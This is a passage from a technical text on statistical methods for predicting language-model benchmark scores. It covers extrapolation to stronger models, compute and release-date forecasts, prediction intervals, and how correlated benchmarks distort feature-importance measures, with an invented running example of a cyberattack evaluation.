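For a core set that is small relative to the benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the variance by about a quarter and the typical error by about 13%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that the augmented estimator reduced error by an average of 12.6% on stronger models, compared with 30.4% on familiar ones. On stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though modestly, and its advantage shrank to 2.3% with 200 questions.

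For a stronger model, running more questions reduces the error more than any of these methods. The plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, while the augmented estimator with 50 questions had an error of 4.0. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt write that doubling the questions also makes the plain average better than every other method on familiar models, but their own averaged results contradict this. The plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points on those models, and two of the ridge methods had lower errors with only 50.

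### A second test of extrapolation

Bowyer and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven benchmarks, with core sets of 10% of the questions and 30 source models. Like Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, they predicted the strongest 30% of models, but they drew the source models from either the weakest half or the weakest 70%, which extends right up to the weakest target. The mean absolute errors, in points, were as follows.

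| Method | Similar models | Sources from weakest 70% | Sources from weakest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, non-redundant questions; ridge with pairs | 1.54 | 7.58 | 10.54 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets; ridge | 1.93 | 7.36 | 10.46 |
| Item response model mixed with weighted average | 1.85 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Random questions; plain average | 2.80 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| Random questions; augmented estimator | 2.38 | 2.85 | 2.89 |

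The method that did best on similar models had almost seven times its usual error when the source models came from the weakest half. Closing the gap between source and target models reduced this method's error, but it was still more than twice that of the plain average. The augmented estimator had the lowest error in both extrapolation tests, although its margin of error overlapped that of the plain average.

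The regressions also became much worse at ranking models. With sources from the weakest half, the Kendall rank correlation of ridge with pairs fell from 0.84 to 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs of strong models came out in the wrong order. The plain average had a correlation of 0.76, with about one pair in eight in the wrong order. A regression that can't estimate strong models' scores may therefore also be a poor guide to which of them to test first.

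Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard data that Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had already processed. Their test confirms the result under different settings but adds no new models. It also suggests that extrapolating to stronger models is harder than predicting for unfamiliar model families, because ridge with pairs was about as accurate as usual on held-out families.

The evaluator with a cyberattack test can get the safest estimate by running a random sample of the exercises and averaging the results. But such tests often contain few exercises, so a sample can be imprecise. If a model would complete 30% of 40 exercises, its average on ten chosen at random has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

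### Predicting later releases

An evaluator who hasn't run any part of a test has no sample to average, so BenchPress must infer the missing score from the target model's results on other benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 models using only earlier releases, the median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Because known scores count as zero errors here, the medians exaggerate the benefit of revealing more scores. For a model with 30 scores, ten of which are known, the reported median of 2.57 points is only about the 25th percentile of the errors on the 20 unknown scores. If those errors follow an exponential distribution, their median is about 2.57 / 0.415, or 6.2 points. The same rough correction gives the other figures in the table.

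| Known scores | Reported median error | Approximate median error on hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 6.2 |

Under these assumptions, the first five scores bring most of the improvement and the next five add little. The exact figures depend on the shape of the error distribution and on how many scores each model has.

The choice of targets also limits what the test can show about future models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 that had more than 20 scores. They left out the newest models because the older ones would have made up almost the whole matrix, so the test would hardly have simulated prediction from historical data. A newly released model with three published results is harder to predict than these targets. Later models also aren't necessarily stronger, since developers keep releasing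 small, cheap ones. The BenchPress test therefore mixes interpolation with extrapolation, whereas every target in the core-set tests outscored every source model.

### Forecasts from release dates

A model that doesn't exist yet has no scores at all, so a forecast has to start from something else. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six routes to a benchmark score. Two of them fit a sigmoid directly to the release date or to the logarithm of training compute. The other four first estimate a general measure of capability:

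capability = c × input + d

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(u × capability + v))

The input is the release date or the logarithm of compute. Capability is either the first principal component of several benchmark scores or the model's rating on LMArena. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first equation only to frontier models, those that no earlier or less compute-intensive model had beaten. They fitted the second to all models, assuming that the link between capability and score is the same for all of them.

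The backtest divided 38 models into four groups by release date. It fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, then fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. The table shows each route's root mean squared error for frontier models, in points, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
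|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using a capability measure as an intermediate step reduced the error of forecasts based on release date, but using the Arena rating this way greatly increased the error of forecasts based on compute. Each group contained few frontier models, so small differences in the table mean little.

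In a separate test on all models, Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from each measure's actual value. The error was 6.8 points for the principal component, 8.0 for the Arena rating, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for the release date. The release date predicts the score of any given model poorly because weak models are released alongside strong ones. It works better for the frontier, which tends to advance steadily.

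Pimpale and colleagues then forecast results for January 2026 on three tests of models acting as agents. They used the Arena rating as the intermediate measure because it was available for almost every frontier model. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the expert baseline has a score of 1.

| Test | Simple set-up | Best public set-ups | Date of a strong result (95% interval) |
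|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best public set-ups. A result from early 2026 can test these forecasts only if its set-up matches, since the two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are 33 points apart. A single model's score can vary almost as much with the set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62.2% with the best public set-up they knew of.

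The forecasts also depend on the trends in the data continuing. Almost all the models used to fit those trends came from a period when developers improved models mainly through more pretraining. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models, which use more computation while answering, could make progress faster than forecast. Some of their backtests covered only two months, so they give little evidence about how accurate forecasts are much further ahead.

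The assumed ceiling also affects these extrapolations. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, the average of its creators' estimates of the best achievable results. If some tasks in a test reject correct solutions, a model might never reach 90%, however capable it becomes.

### How far compute can predict

Developers planning a large training run can use their own smaller models as source models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how much smaller these can be. They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and saved versions from different stages of training. The target was the largest model's success on school mathematics problems, with compute C as the only feature:

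−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

Here the pass rate is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and E₀, C₀ and α are fitted separately for each k. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve to models below a compute limit, predicted the largest model's pass rate, and then raised the limit step by step.

With 1 or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable once the source models included one with about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 10%, that means a prediction between about 8% and 13%. With 10,000 attempts, reliable forecasts required a source model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. The fitted values changed as Schaeffer and colleagues added larger models.

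They also tried a curve with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which has five fitted values instead of three. It fit the existing models more closely but did not predict the largest one significantly better. As in the invented example, a closer fit did not guarantee better extrapolation.

All these models came from one family with consistent training, which is the easiest case for a compute curve. Across the whole field, training methods change over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated boundary curves that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should not exceed, and these curves indicate how much these changes matter.

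Older curves still fitted newer models on four benchmarks, which cover reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, multi-step reasoning and academic knowledge. On these benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Hard mathematics was the main exception, but too many newer models also exceeded the earliest curve for following instructions.

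Zhang, Jin and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 more open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most tasks, the best of these still scored below the older boundaries. Mathematics was again an exception, and its boundary had risen mainly among models with the most compute.

A related analysis used the number of parameters instead of compute and compared the beginning and end of the data. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of these increases may come from training models of the same size on more data, which increases compute without adding parameters. Even so, an old curve for mathematics would have greatly underestimated what a small model could do a few years later.

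The stable results are also limited, because Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked each curve only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already covered. They tested extrapolation in time but not to larger training runs. The curve also describes the upper edge of the scores, and most models fall below it, so it is more useful for estimating how dangerous a model of a given size could be than for predicting a particular model's result.

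### Warning signs

Disagreement among predictors is one sign that a prediction may be unreliable, and an analyst can see it without knowing the true score. In the invented example at the start of this section, the four predictors' estimates for a source model with an ability of −1 are within about 2 points of one another, but their estimates for the new model range from 50 to 105.5.

Agreement between predictors is less informative, because they can share the same mistake. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that several linear regressions had errors of 12.8 to 16.6 points on stronger models. If only such methods are compared, a badly biased estimate could look reliable. A useful comparison includes predictors with different assumptions, such as a regression and the plain average of a random core set.

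A second warning sign is a target model that behaves unlike the source models. For models that answer the same questions, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured similarity by

similarity = average of (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of questions on which the target and a source model are both right or both wrong, c_exp is the share expected if their results were independent, and the average runs over the source models. For example, two models with scores of 80% and 60% would agree on 56% of questions by chance. If they agree on 78%, their similarity is 0.22 / 0.44, or 0.5.

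Almost every method had larger errors on less similar models, even after adjusting for scores near 50% being harder to estimate from a sample. For ridge regression on random questions, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The augmented estimator showed the same pattern. On ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, the augmented estimator with 50 questions was more accurate overall than the plain average of 100 questions, but less accurate for the most dissimilar models. A correlation of −0.2 is weak, so similarity is more useful for finding groups of predictions likely to have large errors than for judging a single prediction.

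Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined both kinds of warning for BenchPress. They fitted a second predictor, either a ridge regression or a small neural network, to estimate how large BenchPress's error was on each hidden score. Its inputs included the spread of several predictors' estimates, how many scores were available for the model and the benchmark, and how strongly these correlated with other models and benchmarks. They tested it only on scores they hadn't used to fit it.

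When they ranked the predictions by estimated risk, the median error was 1.83 points for the most trusted 20%, 2.51 for the most trusted 40%, and 3.10 for the most trusted 60%, compared with about 4.6 for all predictions. Combining the disagreement and data features worked better than using either alone.

An error of 1.83 points is within the normal variation between repeated runs, so the most trusted predictions were about as accurate as the measurements allow. They may not be the most useful predictions, though, because benchmarks on which all models score about the same are easier to predict but show little about how models differ. The test also used randomly hidden scores instead of scores from later or stronger models, so it doesn't establish that the risk estimates would be right for a new frontier model.

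Removing strongly correlated benchmarks increased BenchPress's errors, whereas removing every other benchmark on the same topic made no significant difference. Errors were also smaller for higher-scoring models, so strong models are not inherently hard to predict if the matrix contains others like them, but a model that outperforms all the others has no similarly strong models to be compared with.

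### What a prediction interval guarantees

A risk estimate is more useful as an interval with a stated chance of containing the true score. Conformal prediction builds such an interval from the errors on past predictions. Suppose an analyst leaves 19 known scores out of the fit, predicts them and sorts the absolute errors. If the 18th smallest error is 9 points and the prediction for a new score is 55, the 90% interval runs from 46 to 64.

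If the new error is the same kind of quantity as the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are sorted. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, and in each of those cases the true score lies inside the interval. This guarantee doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution or the predictor to be accurate, although a poor predictor gives wide intervals.

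The argument requires exchangeability, which here means that the new error is as likely as any of the old ones to be the largest, the smallest or anywhere in between. A stronger model violates this condition because its error is likely to be larger than the others. In Bowyer and colleagues' test, ridge with pairs had an average error of 1.5 points on similar models and 10.5 on stronger ones. An interval calibrated on the similar models would extend only a few points either way and miss the true scores of most of the stronger ones. Calibration errors from closely related models are also less informative than the same number of errors from unrelated models.

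Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a conformal method to turn BenchPress's risk estimates into 90% intervals. These intervals widen with estimated risk, which makes them more informative than fixed-width intervals, but the same condition applies to them. Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all predictions, so the misses could be concentrated among the strongest models or on tests of dangerous abilities.

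As a partial remedy, the analyst can run a backtest, predicting each past release using only earlier and weaker models, and build the prediction interval from the errors. This replaces the assumption that the new model resembles the old ones with the weaker assumption that the next advance will be about as hard to predict as previous ones. Even this weaker assumption might have failed for the first reasoning models.

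The evaluator's cyberattack column has only two results, which is too few for any version of this method. A 90% conformal interval needs at least nine calibration errors, since with fewer there is more than a 10% chance that the new error exceeds all the others. Even if both results could be used for calibration, an interval based on the larger error would have only a two-thirds chance of containing the new score. She would have to either use errors from other benchmarks, assuming that cyberattack scores are no harder to predict, or run a random sample of the exercises.

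## How correlated benchmarks mislead interpretation

When benchmarks rise and fall together, the data may not show which coefficients are right in a statistical model that uses them to predict cyberattack scores. The coefficients could therefore mislead an evaluator who uses them to judge which abilities matter most.

Consider an invented example with 20 source models that have results in science, coding and cyberattack exercises. The science and coding scores are standardized and have a correlation of 0.95. The cyberattack result, measured from its own average, follows

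cyberattack = 0.4 × science + 0.4 × coding + error

where the error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The two values of 0.4 are the true coefficients, meaning those that a regression would approach with an unlimited number of similar models. With n models, a correlation of r between the features and a residual standard deviation of s, the fitted coefficients have these standard errors:

each coefficient: s / √[n(1 − r²)] = 0.21

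their sum: s × √(2 / [n(1 + r)]) = 0.07

their difference: s × √(2 / [n(1 − r)]) = 0.42

The gap between a source model's science and coding scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the data contain almost no information about models that are strong in one field and weak in the other. The regression can therefore estimate the combined weight of the two benchmarks well, but not how to divide it between them. If science and coding were uncorrelated, each coefficient would have a standard error of only 0.07.

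A regression on these 20 models might give coefficients of 0.7 for science and 0.1 for coding, even though the true weights are equal. Chance alone produces a gap at least this large in about one sample in six. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that scientific knowledge matters far more than coding skill. On new models similar to the source models, this fit has a typical error of 0.315 instead of 0.300, a difference too small to notice in a test on 20 models.

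| Science score | Coding score | Prediction with 0.4 and 0.4 | Prediction with 0.7 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two rows describe models that don't follow the old correlation. For these models, the choice of coefficients changes the prediction by 0.6, twice the residual spread. For a model that specializes in coding, the wrong fit predicts 0.2 instead of 0.8, which could lead the evaluator to postpone a test that she should run immediately.

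Among the source models, a gap of 2 between the two scores is more than six standard deviations, so none resembles these specialists. Developers could still produce such a specialist by training a model heavily in one field. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an analysis of results on the HELM collection of tasks, reports that changes to a model can improve one ability while impairing another. Correlations among past models partly reflect how developers happened to train them.

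### Variance inflation

The variance inflation factor measures how much the other features increase the uncertainty of a coefficient. For feature j, it is

VIF_j = 1 / (1 − R_j²)

where R_j² comes from a regression that predicts feature j from all the other features. The standard error of a standardized feature's coefficient is then

s / √n × √VIF_j

In the example, R_j² is 0.95², or 0.90, so the factor is about 10.3 and the standard errors are 3.2 times as large as they would be if the benchmarks were uncorrelated. To offset this, the evaluator would need about 205 source models instead of 20. The factor doesn't depend on the target, so she can calculate it before anyone runs a cyberattack test. Statisticians often treat factors above 5 or 10 as a warning.

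Checking correlations between pairs of benchmarks can miss collinearity. An index that averages four unrelated benchmarks has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of them, but the four together determine it completely. In a regression that includes the index and all four benchmarks, the variance inflation factors are infinite, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well.

One unusual model can help more than many ordinary ones. If the evaluator adds a source model that scores 2 in science and 0 in coding, the standard error of the difference between the coefficients falls from 0.42 to about 0.25. She would need about 36 more ordinary models for the same reduction. The improvement assumes that the added model follows the same straight-line relation as the others, and a single peculiar result could distort the whole fit.

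### Ridge and lasso

The ridge penalty on squared coefficients is smallest when correlated benchmarks share the weight equally. In the example, a penalty of λ = 4 multiplies the sum of the two fitted coefficients by 0.91 and their difference by 0.2. A fit of 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.42 and 0.30, which is much closer to the true values.

However, ridge gives similar coefficients whether or not both abilities matter. If the true coefficients were 0.8 for science and 0 for coding, the same penalty would give 0.44 and 0.28 on average. Ridge shrinks the difference between the coefficients and the standard error of that difference by the same factor, so it adds no information about how to divide the weight between them. For a model that scores 2 in science and 0 in coding, the ridge fit of 0.42 and 0.30 predicts 0.85. This is close to the correct 0.8 if the true weights are equal, but only about half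 the correct 1.6 if science alone matters.

Lasso regression penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients instead:

(sum of squared errors) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

The lasso penalty is the same for coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1 as for 0.4 and 0.4, so it does not favour splitting the weight evenly. In the example, lasso subtracts the same amount from both coefficients until the smaller reaches zero. A penalty of λ = 7.8 turns 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.6 and 0. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) lists lasso among the ways to make a linear predictor easier to interpret, because it leaves fewer coefficients to read.

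Which benchmark lasso keeps depends partly on chance. Another sample of 20 models is just as likely to give 0.1 and 0.7, and lasso would then drop science instead of coding. With a penalty of 7.8, it drops one of the two benchmarks in about one sample in six. If their correlation were 0.99, it would drop one in about half of all samples. Refitting on random resamples of the source models reveals this instability, but even a benchmark that lasso keeps every time may just be a slightly less noisy measure of the same ability. The rule that Bowyer and colleagues use to choose non-redundant questions can similarly leave out a relevant question because it overlaps with one already chosen.

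### Permutation importance

Random forests and neural networks have no single coefficient per feature, so analysts often use permutation importance. Leo Breiman introduced this measure for random forests in 2001. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the source models, leaves everything else unchanged and records how much the predictions worsen:

importance = (error with the feature shuffled) − (error with the real values)

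With squared error and a linear regression on standardized features, a feature's importance is on average twice its squared coefficient. In the example, the true coefficients give both benchmarks an importance of 0.32, while the fitted coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1 give 0.98 and 0.02. The fitted coefficients differ by a factor of 7 by chance, and squaring them increases this to a factor of 49.

Shuffling causes an additional problem for flexible predictors because it creates cases unlike any they were fitted to. In the example, science and coding scores would be more than 1 apart for only about one real model in 640, but they are that far apart in almost half of the shuffled cases. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compare this to testing the importance of pregnancy in data that also record sex, where shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

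They measured the effect in a simulation with a known answer:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions to 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 cases each. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9. When the correlation was 0, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for all three types of model. When it was 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear regressions remained correct.

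A smaller simulation shows how this happens. Only x₁ affected the target, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so the real cases lay along a diagonal from low on both features to high on both. For a shuffled case that was high on x₁ and low on x₂, each tree in the forest predicted the average of real cases from one end of the diagonal or the other. Changing x₂ could therefore change the prediction, so x₂ received some importance even though it didn't affect the target. Neural networks fitted to the same kind of data disagreed more about cases further from the diagonal.

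The failure is more severe for some fitted models than for others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the larger simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Their random forest again exaggerated the importance of the correlated features, but their neural network gave almost the same values as it did without correlation. The network explained about 99% of the variation in new data, so it may have learned the true straight-line relation well enough to extrapolate.

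In a second test, on house prices in Boston, the random forest was much less affected than a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. That regression had an R² of 0.92 on held-out houses. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, whereas always guessing the average price would give a squared error of only about 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to realistic values, the feature's importance fell to 0.72. Even a model with a simple form can give misleading importance scores if it includes interactions that the data cannot estimate reliably.

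### Three repairs

Conditional permutation replaces each science score with one that is plausible given the model's other scores. The analyst predicts science from coding, shuffles the prediction errors among the models, and adds them back to the predictions. A model with a coding score of 1 then usually gets a new science score between about 0.3 and 1.6, rather than one from anywhere in the table. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature to a normal distribution to keep the new values within the feature's real range.

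For a linear regression with two standardized features, this gives

importance = 2w²(1 − r²)

or 0.031 for each benchmark in the example, a tenth of the ordinary permutation importance. The measure captures only the information that science scores add to coding scores, which is very little. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct value for x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.167 without correlation to 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9, even though their coefficients are the same in both cases.

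The result also depends on how the analyst generates the plausible values. On the Boston data, the zoning feature had an importance of 54 instead of 0.72 in a version that used knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. An evaluator with 20 models and many benchmarks would have little data for estimating which values are plausible.

Dropping and refitting avoids artificial cases. The analyst removes the science column, fits a new predictor and compares the errors. In the example, the coding coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.78, which compensates for nearly all the predictive information lost with the science scores. Squared error therefore rises by only 0.016, half the importance given by conditional permutation. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that the two measures differ only by a constant factor under squared error, though this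 may not hold for other measures of error.

Both measures can make two important benchmarks look unnecessary. Dropping either science or coding raises the typical error in the example from 0.30 to about 0.32, but dropping both raises it to 0.84. An evaluator who removed every benchmark with a low score on this measure could lose most of the predictor's accuracy. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend also removing correlated features in pairs and refitting the model.

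The choice of measure can change the ranking on real data too. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when they refitted the forest after shuffling the temperature values, presumably because other features carried much of the same information.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) measure how the prediction changes as one feature changes in small steps. For the science score, the analyst divides the range of scores into intervals. For the models in each interval, she moves the science score from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps their other scores fixed and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these changes from the lowest interval to the highest gives a curve, whose variance across the source models can serve as a measure of importance. Because the science score moves only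 within an interval, every artificial case stays close to a real model. In a linear regression on standardized features, the measure equals the square of the feature's weight, w², so the correlation between features does not affect it.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) extended the method to include interactions. In one test, Zhu and Apley fitted a neural network to each of 100 simulated datasets of 200 cases, with two features that had a correlation of about 0.97 and roughly equal true importance. Permutation importance varied much more between datasets than the new measure did. In the most extreme case, the new measure still gave 0.20 for one feature and 0.38 for the other, because it describes the fitted network, and each network divided the weight between the two features differently.

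Borgonovo and colleagues tried a measure built from local effects that does not work. It squares the change within each small interval before averaging. For a straight-line predictor, doubling the number of equal intervals cuts the measure to a quarter. In their simulation, its values and rankings were far from the correct ones.

The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she is deciding whether to stop paying for the science benchmark, she can test this directly by dropping it and refitting the model. If she wants to know how the prediction would respond to a slightly higher science score, local effects are suitable. Ordinary permutation shows how the predictor would perform if someone scrambled the science column, which evaluators seldom need to know. Zhu and Apley object to conditional permutation because it can give a low value to a benchmark with a large coefficient,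 while Hooker and Mentch regard the low value as correct when other benchmarks carry the same information. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "importance" should mean.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes both conditional permutation and refitting as suitable for finding out what a feature adds to the others, but leaves open which works better in practice. To find out only whether two quantities are associated, it suggests testing the association directly, for instance with mutual information, without fitting a predictor first.

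### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they share a payout among players who cooperated to earn it. The analyst starts from the average prediction, reveals the model's scores one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. The order matters, so she averages over all possible orders. With two benchmarks, science receives

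½[v(science) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(both) − v(coding)]

where v is the expected prediction when only the listed scores are known. The Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction.

The analyst must fill in the scores that are not yet revealed. She can draw them independently of the known scores, which produces the same unrealistic combinations as shuffling, or draw values consistent with the known scores. The fit with weights of 0.7 on science and 0.1 on coding predicts 1.6 for a model that scores 2 on both benchmarks. With independent draws, science accounts for 1.4 of that prediction and coding for 0.2.

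With matching draws, a science score of 2 implies an expected coding score of 1.9. This gives v(science) = 1.59 and, by the same reasoning, v(coding) = 1.53. Science receives ½(1.59) + ½(1.6 − 1.53), or 0.83, and coding receives 0.77. Two standard ways of calculating Shapley values therefore give very different explanations of the same prediction.

Shapley values can also be absurd when the predictor extrapolates badly. For one house in the Boston data, worth $8,800, the linear regression with products predicted $6,000. Borgonovo and colleagues found that the property tax rate had a Shapley value of $448,000 for this house. The calculation had used impossible combinations of features, and the regression predicted a price of about minus one million dollars for some of them.

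Matching draws reduce this problem but can assign importance to a benchmark that the predictor doesn't use. If the coding coefficient in the example were exactly zero, coding would still receive about 70% as much importance as science, because the coding score predicts the science score so well. Zhu and Apley measure global importance by averaging the squared Shapley values over all models. The next table applies this and the other measures to the example, listing the value for science first and coding second.

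| Measure | Coefficients 0.4 and 0.4 | Coefficients 0.7 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.031 and 0.031 | 0.096 and 0.002 |
| Dropping and refitting | 0.016 and 0.016 | 0.048 and 0.001 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.49 and 0.01 |
| Shapley, independent draws | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.49 and 0.01 |
| Shapley, matching draws | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.20 and 0.15 |

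The values in the last row would be almost as close together even if science's true weight were seven times that of coding, so their closeness does not show that matching draws have recovered the true coefficients. Every measure in the table is computed from a fitted predictor or its errors, so none can correct a split in weight that the data from the 20 models do not determine.

### Human ratings from 160 benchmarks

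*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) shows how large this uncertainty can be. The study tested whether benchmark scores predict how people rate a chat model's answers. It used four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared the models' answers with GPT-3.5's on a scale from 1 to 7, using over 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. Each model ended up with 55 average ratings for different kinds of request and 160 benchmark scores.

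Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most ratings, although ratings for safety and resisting adversarial prompts tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Each correlation was calculated from only four models, so chance could produce many strong ones. If the benchmark scores were normally distributed and unrelated to the ratings, about 880 of the 8,800 correlations would be above 0.9 or below -0.9.

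The four models also come from one family and differ mainly in size, so any two scores that rise with size will correlate. The MMLU questions on nutrition and a word-sorting task were among the benchmarks with the highest average correlations. This is probably because larger models do better on these benchmarks and also write better answers, rather than because knowledge of nutrition makes a model more pleasant to talk to.

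A table of correlations based on four models can have at most three independent patterns, whatever the models' abilities are. Schaeffer and colleagues found only three in the four-model table and interpreted them as three underlying dimensions of performance.

They fitted a linear regression with about 150 benchmark features to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's ratings, and repeated this for each model. Most of the predicted ratings were close to the actual ones. This accuracy is possible with so few models because the choice of weights has little effect on the predictions when almost every score rises with model size.

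Three results cannot determine the individual weights. They fix at most three combinations of roughly 150 weights and a constant, which leaves about 148 independent ways to change the weights without affecting the fit. Software usually chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty shrinks to zero. Among benchmarks that rise and fall together, this solution gives the largest weights to those whose raw scores vary most, so a large weight may reflect a benchmark's scale more than its relevance.

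Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that benchmarks with consistently large regression weights are probably more predictive. But they declined to draw strong conclusions about individual benchmarks, because the regression had far more features than models. They also cautioned that the small sample and the assumption of a linear relation may limit how well the predictions generalize to other models. Their results support using benchmarks to predict ratings within this family, but don't show which benchmark to improve to please users.

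### Prediction and causation

Even a precisely estimated coefficient can have several meanings. *Feature Importance* (2023), by Verdinelli and Wasserman, distinguishes a feature's importance in a fitted model, its importance in the process that generates the data, and its causal importance, meaning what would happen if someone changed the feature. A software paper, *xplainfi* (2026), adds that importance measures based on prediction error describe how much a model relies on a feature when that feature is disturbed in one particular way, not statistical dependence in general.

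A large coefficient for coding could mean that coding scores are useful for prediction, that coding and cyberattack scores share a cause, or that coding skill itself improves cyberattack performance. Usefulness for prediction is the easiest to establish, because a test on held-out models is enough. Molnar and colleagues give an example of a useful predictor that is not a cause. Wet ground today helps predict tomorrow's weather because it indicates today's weather, although hosing down the street would not bring rain.

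A shared cause can reproduce the two-benchmark example exactly. Suppose that each model has a general capability g, with a standard deviation of 1, and that

science = 0.975g + a part specific to science

coding = 0.975g + a part specific to coding

cyberattack = 0.8g + a part specific to cyberattacks

where the specific parts are independent of one another and have standard deviations of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.27. Neither science nor coding skill has any direct effect on cyberattack performance. The correlation between science and coding is nevertheless 0.95, and a regression on unlimited data gives coefficients of 0.4 and 0.4 with a residual spread of 0.3. If all the parts are normally distributed, the scores follow the same distribution as they would if science and coding skill each contributed 0.4 directly. No number of additional models of the same kind could distinguish the two explanations.

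The two explanations lead to different results once someone intervenes. A developer takes an average model, which scores 0 on everything, and trains it on science questions until its science score reaches 2, without changing anything else. The regression predicts a cyberattack score of 0.8. That prediction is right if science skill contributes directly to the cyberattack score. If general capability drives all three scores, the cyberattack score is still 0 and the prediction is a false alarm.

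Including the coding score in the regression doesn't remove this problem, because coding is an imperfect measure of general capability, g. The science score therefore still carries some information about g, and its coefficient remains at 0.4 even though science has no effect. Kearns includes model size as a possible upstream cause of capabilities, but states that his method does not allow causal inference.

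Release date can also act as a common driver. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate over three years, and average scores on two benchmarks both rise by 20 points a year for unrelated reasons. Individual models scatter independently around each trend, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Over the whole period, the correlation is 0.82, and a regression of one benchmark on the other has a slope of 0.82. Among models released on the same day, the correlation and slope are both zero. Adding release date to the regression would bring the slope to zero here, because the date fully accounts for the shared trend. Differences in data, methods and computation are harder to record so completely.

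A feature can also predict an outcome only because it is correlated with the real cause. Zhu and Apley recount how sailors who ate citrus fruit avoided scurvy, but boiled citrus juice didn't protect them because boiling degrades vitamin C, which prevents the disease. A coding benchmark might similarly predict cyberattack ability only because both require persistence over many steps. Training a model on short programming puzzles could then raise its coding score without making it any better at attacks.

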